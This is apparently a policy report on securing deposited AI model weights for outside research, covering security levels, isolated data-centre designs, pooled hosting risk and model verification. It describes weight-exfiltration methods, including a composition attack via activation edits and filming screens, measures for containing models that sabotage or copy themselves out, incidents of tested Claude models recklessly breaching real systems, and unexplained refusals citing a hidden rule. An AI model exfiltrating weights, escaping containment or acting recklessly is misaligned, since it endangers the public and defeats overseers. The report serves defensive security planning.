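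Unclassified machines at national laboratories have similar users to university machines but are better protected. Fermilab's quick response is evidence of competent monitoring, and laboratories can vet visitors more thoroughly than universities do. But the machines are still connected to the internet, and the SharePoint campaign reached the laboratories' parent department, the Department of Energy, before a fix existed. SL4 is the security level meant to stop state groups of that kind, so an unclassified machine should not hold weights that such a group would try hard to steal.

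Classified networks, such as the one that holds OpenAI's models on Venado, are the only existing sites that might plausibly meet SL4. They have no outside connection, and guards and security clearances restrict who can get access. They may still not meet SL4, because it also requires hardware that limits output, and no laboratory has said publicly that it uses such hardware. None of the three kinds of centre can achieve SL5 if RAND's 2024 judgement that nobody could do so still holds.

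A developer could reasonably place a retired model on an unclassified laboratory machine today, provided the laboratory encrypted the weights, limited outgoing data and kept other projects off the same processors. A current model would need a separate machine with its own network, its own administrators and a short list of users. This would in effect be a new facility on the laboratory's site, though the laboratory could still supply guards, electricity and experience in vetting people.

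## Designs for a data centre that could keep weights from a state

Two groups have published designs for new data centres that might reach SL5, the level that RAND thought unattainable in 2024. RAND has designed one that does little besides run a finished model. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, has drafted a standard that also covers training and research. Both designs protect weights by fixing in advance which software may run beside them and by letting very little data out. A research host would have to modify either design, because interpretability researchers want to write new code every day and take large recordings out of the data centre.

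### What RAND requires from SL3 to SL5

SL3 requires an interface that resists copying, SL4 adds hardware limits on output, and SL5 adds isolation from outside networks. For both of the top levels, RAND (2024) also strongly recommends confidential computing wherever it is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists the conditions that RAND attaches:

- The trusted execution environment has to resist physical attacks as well as hostile software.
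- The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside that environment and stay there.
- Engineers have to specify, audit and sign the code in advance. The audit has to confirm that the code uses the weights only for its task and doesn't leak them.

The rule about code would change researchers' daily work the most. At SL3, researchers could run an experiment the same day they wrote it, as long as the interface prevented copying, but at SL4 somebody has to audit the experiment first.

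RAND assumed that a commercial model has to be online for customers at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A research host has no customers, so it can cut connections that a chatbot business needs.

### Confidential inference and its limits

Confidential inference means running a model inside a trusted execution environment. Anthropic wrote its account of the method with Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular.

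The developer sends encrypted weights and releases the key only after attestation. For this, the host's security hardware takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts, beginning with the code that boots it, and signs the list. The developer's key server then compares the list with the one for the approved program. (Methods for computing on numbers that stay encrypted are still too slow for large models.)

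NVIDIA has published a reference design on this pattern for companies that want to run somebody else's closed model on their own premises. The model's owner keeps exclusive control of the weights, and the customer decides which data goes in and where the answers go. A deposit could start from the same design but would face four limits.

**Physical attacks.** Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the Task Force's draft, that chip makers do not promise their chips will resist an attacker who opens the machine. A company that rents machines from a large cloud provider may accept this risk. But in a deposit, the host owns the building and employs the technicians, who are among the people the developer worries about.

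NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected environment in the computer's central processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Someone who defeats that protection may also be able to reach the weights on the AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that isolate their own memory and check their own code.

**Links between chips.** A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill at least 15 of the H200 processors that NDIF uses, so data has to travel constantly between chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their paper, but the SL5 draft requires the links to be encrypted.

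A trusted execution environment switches off breakpoints, traces and performance counters so that nobody can watch or alter the program from outside while it runs. Interpretability tools watch or alter a model as it runs, so they would have to be part of the approved program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention interpretability and fine-tuning as possible uses of the technology, but their design covers only answering queries.

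### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a strategy for purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models. The design ranges from the overall concept to the circuits and has four main elements.

- **Partitions** divide the site into separate systems, so that an intruder who takes over one does not control the rest.
- **Data diodes** are links that carry data in one direction only. A typical diode has a light source at one end, a sensor at the other and no fibre running back.
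- **Formally verified protocols** govern how data passes between partitions. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input.
- **Minimal, purpose-built parts** do only what the site needs. Every extra feature could contain a flaw, and engineers can prove far more about a small program than about an ordinary operating system with millions of lines of code.

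At a site built from these elements, a researcher could type a question at a terminal, and an intake partition would put it into a fixed format and reject anything that does not fit. The question would then cross a diode into the partition that holds the model. That partition could not reply along the same link, even to confirm that the question arrived, so the intake partition would add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

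The model's partition contains the weights and the software that runs them. It has no web browser, no remote login and no way to install programs. It computes the answer and sends it through another diode to a release partition, which checks the answer's format, counts its bytes against a daily allowance and passes it to the researcher.

The incoming diode stops data from leaking out through the entrance, and the outgoing diode stops an intruder from sending commands in through the exit. But the outgoing diode still lets data out, so an intruder who had already taken over the model's partition could steal the weights by sending them out disguised as answers. The exit therefore also needs an egress limit.

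*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work on compression to about one bit per weight, which would shrink a trillion-weight model to 125 gigabytes. To make stealing those weights take five years, the host would have to limit all outgoing data to about 68 megabytes a day, or 0.8 kilobytes a second, which is slower than a dial-up modem. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 kilobytes, so the site could still send out about 17,000 of them a day.

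Ordinary software should not enforce this limit on how fast data can leave, because an intruder could change the software. A slow cable would be safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* compares a cable's bandwidth to the strength of a robot that can lift only 5 kilograms, a limit that holds even when the safety rules fail. The limit has to cover every cable. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, warns that thieves can also use the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines.

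A formal proof covers only the properties written into the specification. If the specification leaves out timing, a program can satisfy it and still leak information through the length of its pauses.

RAND believes builders could create such a site today with proven technology, and urges them to begin detailed designs and prototypes. Its SL5 rating therefore applies to a plan that no real attacker has tested. RAND also accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It does not list research, but a deposited model could serve as a pilot project.

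### The SL5 Task Force's standard

The Task Force began work in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project to give American AI companies the option of SL5, and says current industry best practice falls short of that level. The draft standard followed in March 2026. Its named contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

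Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They mainly have in mind a company whose models are close to doing AI research without people.

The standard places a company's systems in an SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network, and in smaller areas inside it called Weight Enclaves. The network can include offices in several cities, linked by encrypted lines, as long as every office meets the same physical rules. Each enclave must be within a single building. Any system that works directly on the weights has to run in an enclave, including systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. This makes the standard a better starting point for a deposit than RAND's design,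 which covers only inference.

Three rules for enclaves would affect researchers directly:

- Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run.
- Nobody may write and run code interactively there.
- Hardware caps the data that leaves, so that the weights stay inside even if nobody notices the theft.

The authors have not set a figure for the cap. They assume that a model is much larger than the results people need from it, and concede they would need other controls if it were not. For large calculations, they suggest doing the analysis inside the enclave and sending out only a summary.

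**The building.** The draft bases its physical rules on those for the rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Every entrance has two interlocking doors to control access. Shielded racks weaken radio signals from the machines by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

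Each staff job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs an escort from that level throughout the visit. A host with a dozen visiting researchers would have to pay for a lot of escorting or vet them all to the same level as its own custodians.

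The draft concentrates on work that an organisation cannot rush, such as building secure rooms, buying hardware and setting up a vetting programme. Security features in AI chips take years to add because the manufacturer has to include them before finalising the design. A university or a national laboratory buys too few chips to influence that design, so a host would depend on the large AI companies to demand the features it needs.

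RAND's optimism about today's technology is compatible with the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 because they want to build different things. RAND needs small, custom-made parts for one narrow task. The Task Force wants general-purpose AI chips that can safely run research code that keeps changing, and current chips do not meet its requirements. A deposit for interpretability is closer to the Task Force's problem, so 2028 or 2029 is more realistic for a host that wants SL5.

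### Where a private host would need the state

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private organisation can do all of this alone. In their draft, they identify several areas where a government has better tools.

| Need | What a private host can do | What a government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted staff | Disclosure forms, interviews, monitoring | Clearances, shared information, new legal powers |
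| Encrypted links between sites | Commercial devices from two suppliers | Devices certified by the National Security Agency |
| Trustworthy chips | Inspections and lists of approved suppliers | Access to the government's trusted suppliers |
| Approval of the building | Certification by its own security chief | Official accreditation |

The draft treats vetting as the most serious of these. Private investigators can use only records they can legally access. The draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it calls for.

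A deposit would ease one of these problems without government help. A company that certifies its own building has a reason to be lenient, but a developer could inspect a host's building before handing over the weights, and refuse if it found faults.

Others want the government to do much more. The think tank IFP has proposed a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility. If they are right, a classified government laboratory is the natural host, since it already has cleared staff and accredited rooms. But to protect its model from foreign states this way, the developer would have to give its own government a copy.

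Most deposits would not need SL5. A retired model with open equivalents is a poor target for a billion-dollar operation, and SL3 may be enough for it. Official guidance for SL3 may also be coming, since NIST (2026) scheduled talks on both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 at a workshop in July.

### Which experiments would survive

The table applies the two designs to the research a deposit is meant to support. It assumes RAND's site would run only the inference software its builders installed.

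| Experiment | RAND's inference site | SL5 Weight Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and scoring the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Running an existing probe | Only if built in | Yes, with signed code |
| Swapping activations | Only if built in | Yes, with signed code |
| Training a new probe | No | Yes, if the analysis stays inside |
| Using gradients to find an attack | No | Yes, with signed code |
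| Fine-tuning | No | Yes, if the new weights stay inside |
| Downloading activations in bulk | No | No |
| Exploring with new code at each step | No | No |

Most of the experiments in the enclave column produce results small enough to fit easily within 68 megabytes a day. Only bulk downloads of activations would exceed that amount.

The ban on interactive coding would slow researchers more, because every revision needs another review. Thirty reviews of two working days each would take about three months. The host could avoid much of this delay by approving a flexible program once and letting researchers change its settings, such as the layer, the prompt or the activations to replace. With NNsight's older intervention graphs, for example, the host would sign the graph-reading program and each operation it allows, and researchers would submit new graphs as data.

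A researcher can steal weights through a series of operations that each look like an ordinary activation edit. If the researcher uses a setter to give a simple layer the input 1 followed by zeros, a getter returns the first column of the layer's weights. Repeating this with the 1 in each of the other positions returns the remaining columns.

Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of trick a composition attack, and identify two promising defences. The chip can accept operations only in an approved order, or engineers can merge several operations into one block and verify the block as a whole. Either would suit a product that repeats the same operations, but interpretability researchers combine operations in new ways, and the paper lists as an open question whether these defences are feasible for interpretability. Until somebody answers it, a host that accepts flexible graphs has to assume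 that a determined user can read some of the weights, and rely on the egress limit to keep the amount small.

Another conflict concerns the data researchers bring in. The draft requires the host to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes a screening for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model. It treats jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, as malicious code, but a safety researcher may bring thousands of them as test material. The host would need a way to admit data it knows to be hostile, with human reviewers to check that the data contains nothing else. According to the draft, current screening cannot reliably catch a skilled attacker anyway.

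*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a forum post about outside audits, suggests a secure room where auditors can work freely but cannot bring in or remove paper or storage devices. It also suggests a less strict option, stripped-down laptops with only a screen and a keyboard, so that data leaves at roughly the speed a person can read and type.

That speed limit no longer applies if the researcher has a camera. A common laptop screen could show a pattern of about 130,000 black and white squares, each four pixels wide, which carries 16 kilobytes. At ten patterns a second, a phone could film the 125-gigabyte model in about nine days. The host can prevent this by limiting the data it sends to each laptop, but then charts and images also arrive slowly. A secure room that bans cameras lets the host send data to the screen faster, so a host with current weights would do better to open a few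 such rooms near universities. The SL5 draft permits remote offices of this kind, but each must be built to the full standard.

### Containing the hosted model

Isolation also has to protect the outside world from the model. Thiergart and colleagues count models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out as insider threats. Their first draft has no measures specific to such models, because many of the defences against states would also work on them. For example, the cap on outgoing data stops both spies and the model itself from sending out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also consider that an advanced model might signal through the radio noise of its own hardware, which is one reason for the shielded racks.

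Isolation that depends on correct settings can fail. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

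At a site with no cable to the internet, the same mistake would not have connected the models to anything outside. This is a good reason for a host to rely on physical disconnection instead of firewall rules, even if its model is too old for any state to want. Researchers who study how models behave as hackers or office assistants would need a simulated network inside the site, on machines well away from those that store the weights and run the release checks.

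An egress limit protects much less against harm from the model than against theft of its weights. A thief has to move gigabytes, whereas a model could do harm with a few kilobytes, for example by writing a program with a hidden flaw that a researcher then runs outside the site. The release partition can check the length and format of an answer but cannot detect dishonest advice. The host could let researchers take away text and numbers but require any code written by the model to stay on site, where they could run it on a machine with no outside connection. This would hardly affect interpretability research, but it would hamper anyone studying how well the model programs, because they could publish their scores but not the programs behind them.

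## Amazon Bedrock and the risk of keeping several developers' weights together

A neutral host would probably hold models from several developers, because comparing competitors' models is one of the best reasons to have such a host. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), already sells access to more than 100 models through a service called Bedrock, including closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. AWS has had to keep these companies' weights separate, and a research host could copy some of its methods. But a thief who took full control of Bedrock might get several leading models at once.

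### How AWS holds other companies' models

AWS divides its cloud into accounts, each with its own storage, machines and permissions. Programs in one account cannot reach another without permission. For Bedrock, AWS keeps a separate "model deployment account" for each model developer, and the developers cannot enter these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and there is one per developer in every region where the service runs, according to AWS's data-protection documentation.

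AWS's *Amazon Bedrock User Guide* (2024) described an arrangement in which each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account", though this was not software escrow. Bedrock could call the models there, but the escrow account had no permission to access Bedrock. Newer documentation instead describes a "deep copy", in which AWS copies the software that runs and trains a model into the deployment account after the developer delivers the model. The developer keeps the original, so Bedrock adds at least one copy of every model, and probably one for each region that offers it.

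| Party | Can reach | Shut out of |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own original | The deployment account, customers' prompts and answers, Bedrock's logs |
| Customer | Answers, and private fine-tuned versions of some models | Weights, activations, other customers' data |
| AWS staff | Automated tools for running the service | Logging in to the machines that run the models |

AWS uses Mantle, the software that now runs Bedrock's models, to block access by its own staff. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Mantle has no program that would let an operator log in and type commands. It accepts only signed updates, and the parts that handle weights must also prove through attestation which software they are running. The design covers every model on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

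This is a large improvement on an ordinary supercomputer, but AWS's explicit promise covers customers' prompts and answers. Its security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle also protects model weights, but she didn't explain who can read the stored files or who holds their keys. AWS staff also have to write and sign the updates, so a dishonest insider could try to get a harmful one approved.

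The promise about prompts also has exceptions. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and its staff may read what the automatic filters flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS doesn't share these records with the developers. The security firm Securosis complained in June 2026 that AWS had introduced data retention with new models without warning. Researchers at a deposit would face the same problem if a developer attached new monitoring conditions to its next model, so their agreement with the host should fix the privacy terms in advance.

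### The closed models on Bedrock in late 2026

AWS's *Models at a glance* listed these closed models, among others, in early November 2026.

| Developer | Closed models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and older versions back to Claude 3 Haiku |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| xAI | Grok 4.7, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.3 |
| Amazon | The Nova models |

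Smaller companies such as Writer, Luma AI and TwelveLabs also have closed models on Bedrock. The list includes Google's open Gemma models but not Gemini. Many of the other entries are open-weight.

Bedrock also holds models that their developers consider too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, restricted because of its hacking ability, arrived on 7 April, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The "research" in that title refers to security teams looking for flaws in software, not outsiders studying the model. On Bedrock, only eligible customers can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find and reproduce software vulnerabilities.

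Customers send requests to the models through an API and receive answers, but they cannot access the models' internals. If a customer fine-tunes a model, AWS trains a separate copy, which the customer uses through the same API, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*. Bedrock has no standard way to request activations or gradients, so, much like Venado, it holds the weights without supporting research on the models' internals. Amazon is also not neutral, since it sells its own Nova models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. OpenAI and xAI accept this because Bedrock brings them customers, which a research host would not.

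No theft of weights from Bedrock appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence that the service is safe. Bedrock opened in September 2023, and even if the chance of a theft were 10% every year, the chance of three years without one would be 73%. AWS added OpenAI's frontier models only on 28 April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026), so the present collection of weights is much newer than the service.

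### What a pool adds to the risk

The obvious objection to a pool is that it attracts attackers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the concentration of value in frontier training centres draws capable states and sophisticated insiders. It also warns that someone who takes over the systems that manage a cluster's machines can spread across the whole cluster. The paper deals with centres that have one owner and train one company's models. A pool gives attackers several companies' models to target, and the same management systems may control them all.

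Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each face a 2% chance per year that somebody steals their model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.02^5, about 1 in 300 million.

Now the developers place copies with a shared host that has a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, and a thief who breaks in gets everything. The chance of at least one theft rises by less than one percentage point, to 1 − 0.98^5 × 0.99, or 10.5%. But the chance of losing all five at once rises from almost nothing to about 1%.

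The table adds the average number of models stolen per year, and some other arrangements. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | At least one model stolen | All five stolen | Average stolen per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers only (2% each) | 9.6% | Under 1 in a million | 0.10 |
| Developers plus one pool (1%) | 10.5% | 1% | 0.15 |
| Developers plus five separate hosts (1% each) | 14.0% | Under 1 in a million | 0.15 |
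| Developers plus five weaker hosts (3% each) | 22.4% | Under 1 in a million | 0.25 |

The pool raises the average number of stolen models by half, even though the first column changes only slightly. Five equally secure separate hosts would raise it by the same amount but spread the thefts over more years. A government that could tolerate losing one model but not all five would prefer separate hosts. The pool is better if even one loss would be a disaster.

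### Linked thefts and adaptable attackers

Thefts from different developers are unlikely to be independent. The companies buy software and equipment from many of the same suppliers, and one flaw can expose all of them, as the SharePoint intrusions showed. Suppose about half of each developer's 2% risk of theft comes from a shared weakness that would expose all five together. The chance of losing all five is then 1% before anyone deposits weights in the pool, and 2% afterward. That increase is still bad, but it is proportionally much smaller than a rise from almost nothing.

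Bedrock is a shared weakness of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Amazon have all put models there, so a complete break-in could already expose models from all four. The example's starting assumption, that a simultaneous loss is almost impossible, therefore no longer holds. A research pool would be a second place where such a loss could happen.

The example also assumes that attackers put the same effort into each target regardless of what it holds, but a sensible thief would favor the pool, where one break-in yields the most. Suppose attackers shift some of their effort from the developers to the pool, so that each developer's risk falls to 1.5% and the pool's rises to 3%. The chance of at least one theft is then 10.1%, slightly lower than with fixed effort, but the chance of losing all five triples to 3%. A rich state might instead attack the pool while still attacking the developers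 as hard as before.

How much the total loss matters depends on what the thief wants. A state that only wants to use a capable model needs the best one, and the other four add little. For the developer of that best model, a host with a 1% yearly chance of theft raises the yearly risk from 2% to about 3%, whether the host holds one model or five, as long as the extra models don't attract more attackers. But a thief who wants to learn how each company trains its models, or to find weaknesses in every AI product an adversary uses, gains something from each additional set of weights, and a shared host puts these competitors' secrets in one place.

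### One strong site against several weak ones

Supporters of a pool can reply that one well-funded site may be safer than several weak ones. Guards, hardware and night-time monitoring cost almost as much for one model as for five. RAND's advice to keep weights on few systems also supports using one host instead of five. In the example, moving five deposits from weak hosts with a 3% risk each to a pool with a 1% risk cuts the average number of stolen models from 0.25 a year to 0.15. The pool would lose that advantage if the extra interest from attackers tripled its risk.

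This reply assumes that the five deposits will happen anyway. Each deposit adds a place from which a model could be stolen, because the developer still needs the original to serve customers and develop the next version. People who move their gold from their houses to a bank vault, by contrast, leave none at home to steal.

The developer could avoid storing its weights at another site by letting researchers use a copy that already exists. AWS, for example, could build an interface for interpretability research on the models it already runs for customers. But researchers would become a new group with insider access at a site that also serves the public, and Amazon would still not be neutral.

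### The 2015 theft of US personnel records

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held the government's background investigations in one place. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had taken investigation records on 21.5 million people and personnel files on 4.2 million current and former employees. The investigation records included details of people's finances and foreign contacts, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility.

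A House of Representatives committee later reconstructed the events. OPM learned of one intruder in March 2014, watched them for two months and expelled them in late May. But earlier in May, someone had used a contractor's login to enter the network and install a backdoor, which OPM did not discover until April 2015. Most of the investigation records were stolen in July and August 2014.

The size of the loss supports the objection to pools. One theft exposed almost everyone the agency had investigated since 2000, and OPM could not issue these people new histories or fingerprints. But in 2014 attackers also broke into two background-check companies, exposing records on at least 25,000 people at USIS and more than 48,000 at KeyPoint. Keeping records in several places made each of these losses hundreds of times smaller than OPM's, but it did not prevent the break-ins.

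OPM was also poorly defended. Its inspector general had criticised its security for years, and many of its systems didn't require a second proof of identity at login. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen to a well-defended pool of weights. The most useful detail for a host is that the attackers used a login belonging to a contractor, KeyPoint. If staff at five developers can log in to maintain their models, the host has to worry about the security of all five companies.

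### The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

Microsoft is a better test of the argument for one strong site, because few organisations spend more on security. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, a server issues a digital pass signed with a secret key, and other servers accept the pass if the signature is valid. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge a pass for another person without knowing their password.

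In May 2023 a group that Microsoft linked to China began using a stolen key to read email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported in 2024 that the group had entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key could have opened almost any mailbox in Microsoft's online email service for organisations.

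Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It stopped replacing such keys by hand after one replacement caused an outage in 2021, and left the old key in use. A separate flaw made its systems for organisations accept passes signed with this key. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. The board judged the intrusion preventable and criticised the company's security culture.

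The case is strong evidence that money alone does not make a concentrated site safe. But the board found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, such as replacing keys automatically and limiting what each key can open. So a pool of weights can be much safer than Microsoft's email was in 2023, provided no single key opens everything. Separate accounts for each developer give little protection if one administrator, update system or master key controls them all.

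The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs it paid extra for and an alert its staff had written. Developers who deposit weights should have the same chance to catch a theft that the host misses. The host could give each developer a live, tamper-resistant count of how much data leaves the machines that hold its model. The count need not reveal what the researchers are working on.

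### Ways to divide a pool

A host could give each developer's model its own enclave, with separate machines and a separate encryption key. Similarly, Bedrock customers who fine-tune a model can already encrypt the result with their own key and give AWS permission to use it. In a deposit, each developer would hold its own key and release it only after attestation, so the host would have no master key to lose.

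If nine out of ten break-ins at the host in the invented example now reach only one enclave, the chance of losing all five models through the host falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the average number stolen that way falls from 0.05 a year to 0.014. The real benefit depends on what the enclaves still share. If the same technicians repair all of them, or the same program updates them, a thief can still get from one to the next. Removing every shared part would cost nearly as much as running five hosts.

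Separate enclaves would hardly limit comparisons between models. A researcher can run the same experiment in each enclave and compare the resulting scores, charts or probes outside. Only experiments that pass activations directly from one company's model to another's would need a link between enclaves, and the host could refuse those experiments.

Staggered deposits reduce what a thief gains. Each developer could hand over a model only after releasing two newer ones, and the host could set the dates so that it never received several recent models together. A break-in would still expose all five, but most would be old. The delay would most hinder research on abilities that have only just appeared.

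The safest arrangement is to hold one model at a time. Each of the five developers could lend a model for about ten weeks a year, after which the host would destroy its copy. A quick break-in could then take only one model, and the average number stolen through the host would fall to 0.01 a year. But an intruder who stayed unnoticed could collect the models one after another. The second intruder at OPM had access for about eleven months, which is long enough to cover four or five of these ten-week loans. To guard against this, the host would have to wipe and rebuild its machines, including their firmware, between models.

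Ten weeks is short for a research project, and nobody could check a disputed result until the model came back. Every delivery also gives thieves another chance to intercept the weights. These drawbacks are easier to accept when the host is new and has not yet shown that it can detect an intruder. After a successful trial with one retired model, a second developer could add a model in a separate enclave, and the host could keep both for longer.

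## Huawei's British evaluation centre and checking that the deposited model is the deployed one

Even if a host protects a deposited model perfectly, it may learn little about the model people use, because the developer may be serving a different one. British officials had a similar problem with telephone equipment. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, inspected the software in products that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British phone and broadband networks. For most of the following decade, the inspectors could not show that those networks were running the code they had inspected.

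### Who paid for, staffed and oversaw the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre and employed its staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves", according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Concerns Over BTs Chinese Kit* (2013). The committee wanted GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to take over.

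The government refused to replace the centre's Huawei staff with outsiders. Kim Darroch, then the national security adviser, argued in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) that Huawei employees would get full access to the company's products, code and engineers, while outsiders would be restricted by its confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. As a compromise, GCHQ would lead the selection of senior staff, and a GCHQ official would chair a new Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

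The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year, at the government's expense, whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and repeatedly found no major concerns. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the technical work. In 2018 the centre, which had 38 staff at the end of the year, evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, so Huawei's money does not seem to have made it lenient. A host that takes a developer's money could probably stay independent too, if someone other than the developer chose its managers and published its findings.

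Huawei was also willing to place very sensitive files at the centre. Before the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams approved the site, and Huawei's headquarters certified it to hold all of the company's source code.

### Code that nobody could match to the product

Engineers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file the equipment runs. Binaries are very hard to read, so the inspectors in Banbury read the source. To confirm that they had the right source, they had to build it themselves and compare the result with the binary in use. The centre called a match "binary equivalence", and a match could include harmless differences.

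The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes two failures. First, Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre in Banbury only part of the source code in its repositories. It sent everything again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the old one. Second, Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same binary from the same source, which was harder to fix. After a great deal of work on four products, engineers could repeat the build for only one. The board said it could offer only "limited assurance" about the equipment.

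A year later, no British operator had installed that one version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. The inspectors had not finished checking the other three products, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, but they had found out why the builds varied. Huawei built its software on virtual machines that still contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of date and could give different results from the same input. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly. The board concluded that nobody could be confident the inspected source had produced the binaries in British networks.

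These defects came from careless engineering, and the NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. Even a developer with nothing to hide may therefore be unable to prove what it is running. The centre had described many of the same problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* finally recorded matches for eight product builds. But Huawei had achieved them through a special project instead of fixing its normal process, and the NCSC doubted that they would last. Britain's four operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and each needed its own analysis. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that eight builds had passed the test during 2020 and that Huawei had promised matches for all official releases of its network products from that December.

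Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Huawei kept the promise. The government left the board's next report unpublished for nearly two years, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. A deposit agreement could avoid this by letting the host publish without a minister's approval.

When the United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist in 2019, the listing also covered the centre, because Huawei owned it, and delayed some purchases of testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company. A host that belongs to an AI developer can have similar problems when a government penalises the developer.

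### What can differ behind a model's name

Weights are easier to check than Huawei's software in one respect, because researchers can study the same file that the developer runs and nobody has to rebuild it from source. The host can also compute a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. If the host hashes the deposit on arrival and gets the same string a year later, the deposit has not changed. But this check doesn't show whether the files on the developer's servers match the deposit.

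*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the changes a provider can make without telling anyone. The last column of the table adds what a host would need to reproduce them.

| Where the change is | Examples | What the host would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Further training, distillation, compressed weights | A copy of each version in service |
| The system around it | Hidden instructions, filters, search tools, routing between models | The same files and settings, with dates |
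| The product | Differences between the chat page and the API, a switch of model in mid-conversation | A record of which version gave each answer |

DeepSeek's API has offered a model called `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, but the company has replaced the model behind that name several times. Anthropic and Google also offer names that always point to a recent version, and both document this. A paper that gives only one of these names doesn't identify which version the researcher used.

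Hidden parts of the system are harder to track. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, compares two routes to a model under one name. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged instructions. Outsiders could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service had added it.

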